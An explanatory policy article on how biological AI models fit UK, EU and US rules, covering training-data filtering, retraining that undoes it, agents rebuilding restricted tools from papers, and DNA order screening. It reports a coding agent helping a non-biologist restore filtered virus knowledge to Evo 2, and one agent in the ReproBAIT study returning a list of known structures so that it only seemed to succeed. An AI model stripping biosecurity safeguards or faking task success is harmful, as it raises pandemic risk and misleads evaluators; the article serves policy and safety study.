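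A protein language model learns from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. It can fill in a missing part of a sequence or predict whether a mutation will stop a protein from working, and some models can design new proteins. British health officials use biological AI tools to estimate the risk that a strain of bird flu will jump to humans, according to the UK government's 2026 progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy*. The fear is that an expert could use similar tools to design a more dangerous pathogen.

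*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines how the AI Act applies to ESM3, a prominent family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale. The published estimate of ESM3's training compute is 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about 11% of the Act's 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk.

Qureshi and colleagues attach that estimate to the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is the only one that people can download. It almost certainly belongs to the largest, which has 98 billion. A common rule of thumb for training compute is

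C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the small units of data a model learns from. With the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report, the rule gives about 4.5 × 10^23 for the largest version. Going through the data two or three times would account for the rest. For the smallest version it gives only about 6.5 × 10^21.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Share of the 10^25 threshold |
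|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 (published) | 11% |
| ESM3, downloadable version | 1.4 billion | About 6.5 × 10^21 (rule of thumb, one pass through the data) | 0.07% |
| Largest protein model in AISI's October 2026 study | 3 billion | About 5.7 × 10^21 (rule of thumb) | 0.06% |

These models take little compute to train because they cover one subject. A chatbot must be trained on text about law, cooking and programming as well as biology, and the threshold is a rough measure of that breadth.

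For a specialised model, good data may be much scarcer than computing power. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research organisation GovAI, estimates that the protein model AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost $50,000 today. The database of protein structures used to train it cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work.

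Lowering the threshold wouldn't be enough to bring ESM3 under the Act's systemic-risk duties, because those duties apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give models of chess, weather and physical systems as examples that don't count as general-purpose.

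The Act itself is less clear. One recital suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The annex that guides the Commission when it designates systemic-risk models mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. The Commission could rely on these passages to designate ESM3, but it would have to depart from its own guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. An article in Tech Policy Press warns that, until it does, developers of biological models may reasonably conclude that the Act doesn't apply to them.

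In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order, discussed in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the figure for other models. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. The threshold would have covered the largest version of ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale already keeps on its own servers with safety filters, but probably not the version that anyone can download.

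Researchers disagree about how much AI models add to biological risk. Qureshi and colleagues think ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they call this a subjective judgement. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* surveyed existing studies and found that they were often speculative. According to Righetti and colleagues, fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases came with biosecurity tests, though EvolutionaryScale did test ESM3. Requiring developers to test their models would at least produce some evidence about the risk.

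### Leaving dangerous data out

Developers who want to publish a model can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology from the training data of language models. The models did badly on questions about the subject but no worse on other questions. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material, far more than other safeguards had withstood. Several of the researchers worked at AISI.

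Maiwald and colleagues calculate that retraining a model of that size for long enough to undo the filtering would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text.

In October 2026 AISI published a study by Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom are on its staff, that tried the same idea on protein models. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, some on all the data and others with viral proteins removed. Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins, especially the largest models, but left them roughly as good at everything else. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, but almost as much elsewhere.

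Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored nearly all of the lost performance. This took less than $80 of computing, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be a bigger obstacle in much larger models. They tested only one family of models, trained each model once, and measured predictions about viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

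When the researchers removed some virus families from the training data, the models mostly didn't make up for the loss by learning from the others. An attacker would therefore need data on the right family, which supports controlling the data itself. For proteins, most of that data is already public, so restrictions would do more for datasets that scientists have yet to produce.

Righetti and colleagues tested whether removing this kind of safeguard still takes an expert. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to retrain Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. The work took a weekend and about $760, and Claude never refused.

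The retrained model was much better at predicting the viruses it had just trained on, but its improvement on other viruses wasn't statistically significant. The researchers thought the result was safe to publish because other public models were already better at some of the tasks that could be misused. They showed a draft to AISI and the AI Office before publishing. They acknowledge that an AI engineer is not a typical novice, but the experiment suggests that someone with no background in biology can now do work that recently took a specialist several weeks.

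### Rebuilding tools from published papers

A developer that doesn't trust filtering can keep its tool private and choose who uses it. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on a tool's risk, and checks on who its users are. Managed access works less well if an outsider can rebuild the tool from the paper describing it.

AISI and SecureBio tested that possibility in their other October study. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI coding agents 12 hours, one graphics processor and the training data to rebuild each of three tools, without internet access. In some attempts the agents received the whole paper about the tool, and in others only its abstract. The researchers then compared one function of each rebuilt tool with the original.

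The agents matched the original on the simplest tool, a closed-source program for designing molecules. When given the full paper for a tool that designs protein sequences, they achieved average scores ranging from 77% to 110% of the original's. No agent clearly rebuilt the third and most complex tool, which generates protein structures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol returned a list of known structures instead of building the tool, which made it seem to succeed. The original developers' code also did not succeed within 12 hours, so the time limit may have been part of the problem.

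An attempt cost between $13 and $31 on average. Withholding the full paper made little difference. On the protein sequence tool, the average score fell from 92% to 85% when agents saw only the abstract. Some agents may have remembered that tool from their training, since its code has been public for years. There was much less sign of this with the closed-source tool, so that result is more worrying for a developer relying on secrecy.

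Two of the four agents ran on open-weight Chinese models, and Kimi K3 did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the protein sequence tool. The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused. Such a refusal is of limited use if the user can download Kimi K3 instead.

The study leaves out some of the hardest work in copying a restricted tool. Someone attempting it would have to find the training data, which the researchers supplied, and would probably want to reproduce more than one of the tool's functions. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude only that withholding the code doesn't guarantee control over what a tool can do.

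People may not need to rebuild a biological tool if an AI agent can operate an existing one for them. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that these tools have usually required deep expertise and that agents may reduce the expertise needed. It found few tests of whether agents can choose and use such tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes how an agent could pick the right tool, explain it to the user and interpret its output.

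This gives both regimes an indirect way to deal with biological models. AISI could test whether a new general-purpose model can operate, alter or build them, and the AI Office could ask whether developers have tested for this. Righetti and colleagues want developers to run these tests privately, because most now check only whether a model gives dangerous information or helps people use existing tools.

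### Screening orders for DNA

Some people would rather focus on the point where a design becomes a physical object. Scientists can order custom-made DNA from companies. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

There is a strong case for putting effort into screening DNA orders. Screening works the same way whether the attacker used ChatGPT, a retrained Chinese model or a textbook. The rules don't depend on how much computing power went into a model or whether a court considers it general-purpose. British DNA companies can also check orders without US permission. A coding agent might remove a model's safeguards over a weekend, but the attacker would still need the DNA. Righetti and colleagues therefore want mandatory screening, which they expect to hold up better against coding agents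 than filtered data or refusals.

Britain relies on guidance, published in 2024, on checking customers and the sequences they order. The UK government's July 2026 progress report says officials had surveyed how widely people were following the guidance, but gives no figures. Officials planned to decide within a year whether to put the guidance into law. They also promised to consider options for legislating on the risks of AI-enabled biology, which could eventually bring biological models under British law.

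Ministers were considering legislation in August, according to The Straits Times. One option was to amend existing laws to require laboratories to verify that customers were legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities. Ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions with large genetic datasets.

The EU has been slow to pass its detailed screening proposal, which the Commission included in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025. The Commission argued in *European Biotech Act* (2025) that differing or absent national rules raised companies' costs and weakened prevention. The draft would create screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. It also covers benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA and so may remove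 its need for a supplier. A new advisory group would watch for emerging threats, including those from AI models used in biology.

The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's lawmakers, recommended stricter procedures, like those for chemicals used to make illegal drugs, with licences for the people allowed to receive dangerous products (EESC, 2026). Health ministers first debated the regulation in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. At that point they had agreed a position only on a companion directive.

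British and European officials have compared their approaches to screening DNA synthesis orders. They have good reason to keep doing so, because an attacker can avoid strict screening in one country by ordering from another where it is less strict.

### Where screening falls short

Advocates of model testing generally support DNA screening but don't want it to replace testing. Righetti and colleagues recommend both, along with better safeguards on models and controls on dangerous data. Screening software can miss a design that doesn't closely resemble any known danger, and model tests could help show when AI is producing such designs. AI can also help screeners recognise them.

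An attacker who obtains an organism from nature or steals it from a laboratory might never order any DNA. The attacker could still ask a chatbot how to grow it or why an experiment had failed, and the chatbot's safeguards might be the only ones the attacker faces.

DNA screening does not prevent the production of chemical weapons such as sarin, so governments have to restrict the ingredients instead. Screening can also miss toxins from living things, which someone may be able to extract from a plant or make chemically. Britain and four European partners concluded that Russia had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with one such toxin, epibatidine. The British government is now reviewing how easily people can get plants used to make lethal toxins and whether to regulate them.

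Controls on ingredients also have gaps, since many chemicals have ordinary uses and nobody can restrict them all. Safeguards on AI models therefore matter more for chemical weapons than they would if screening could detect orders for the ingredients. Those safeguards are easiest to remove from models that people can download.
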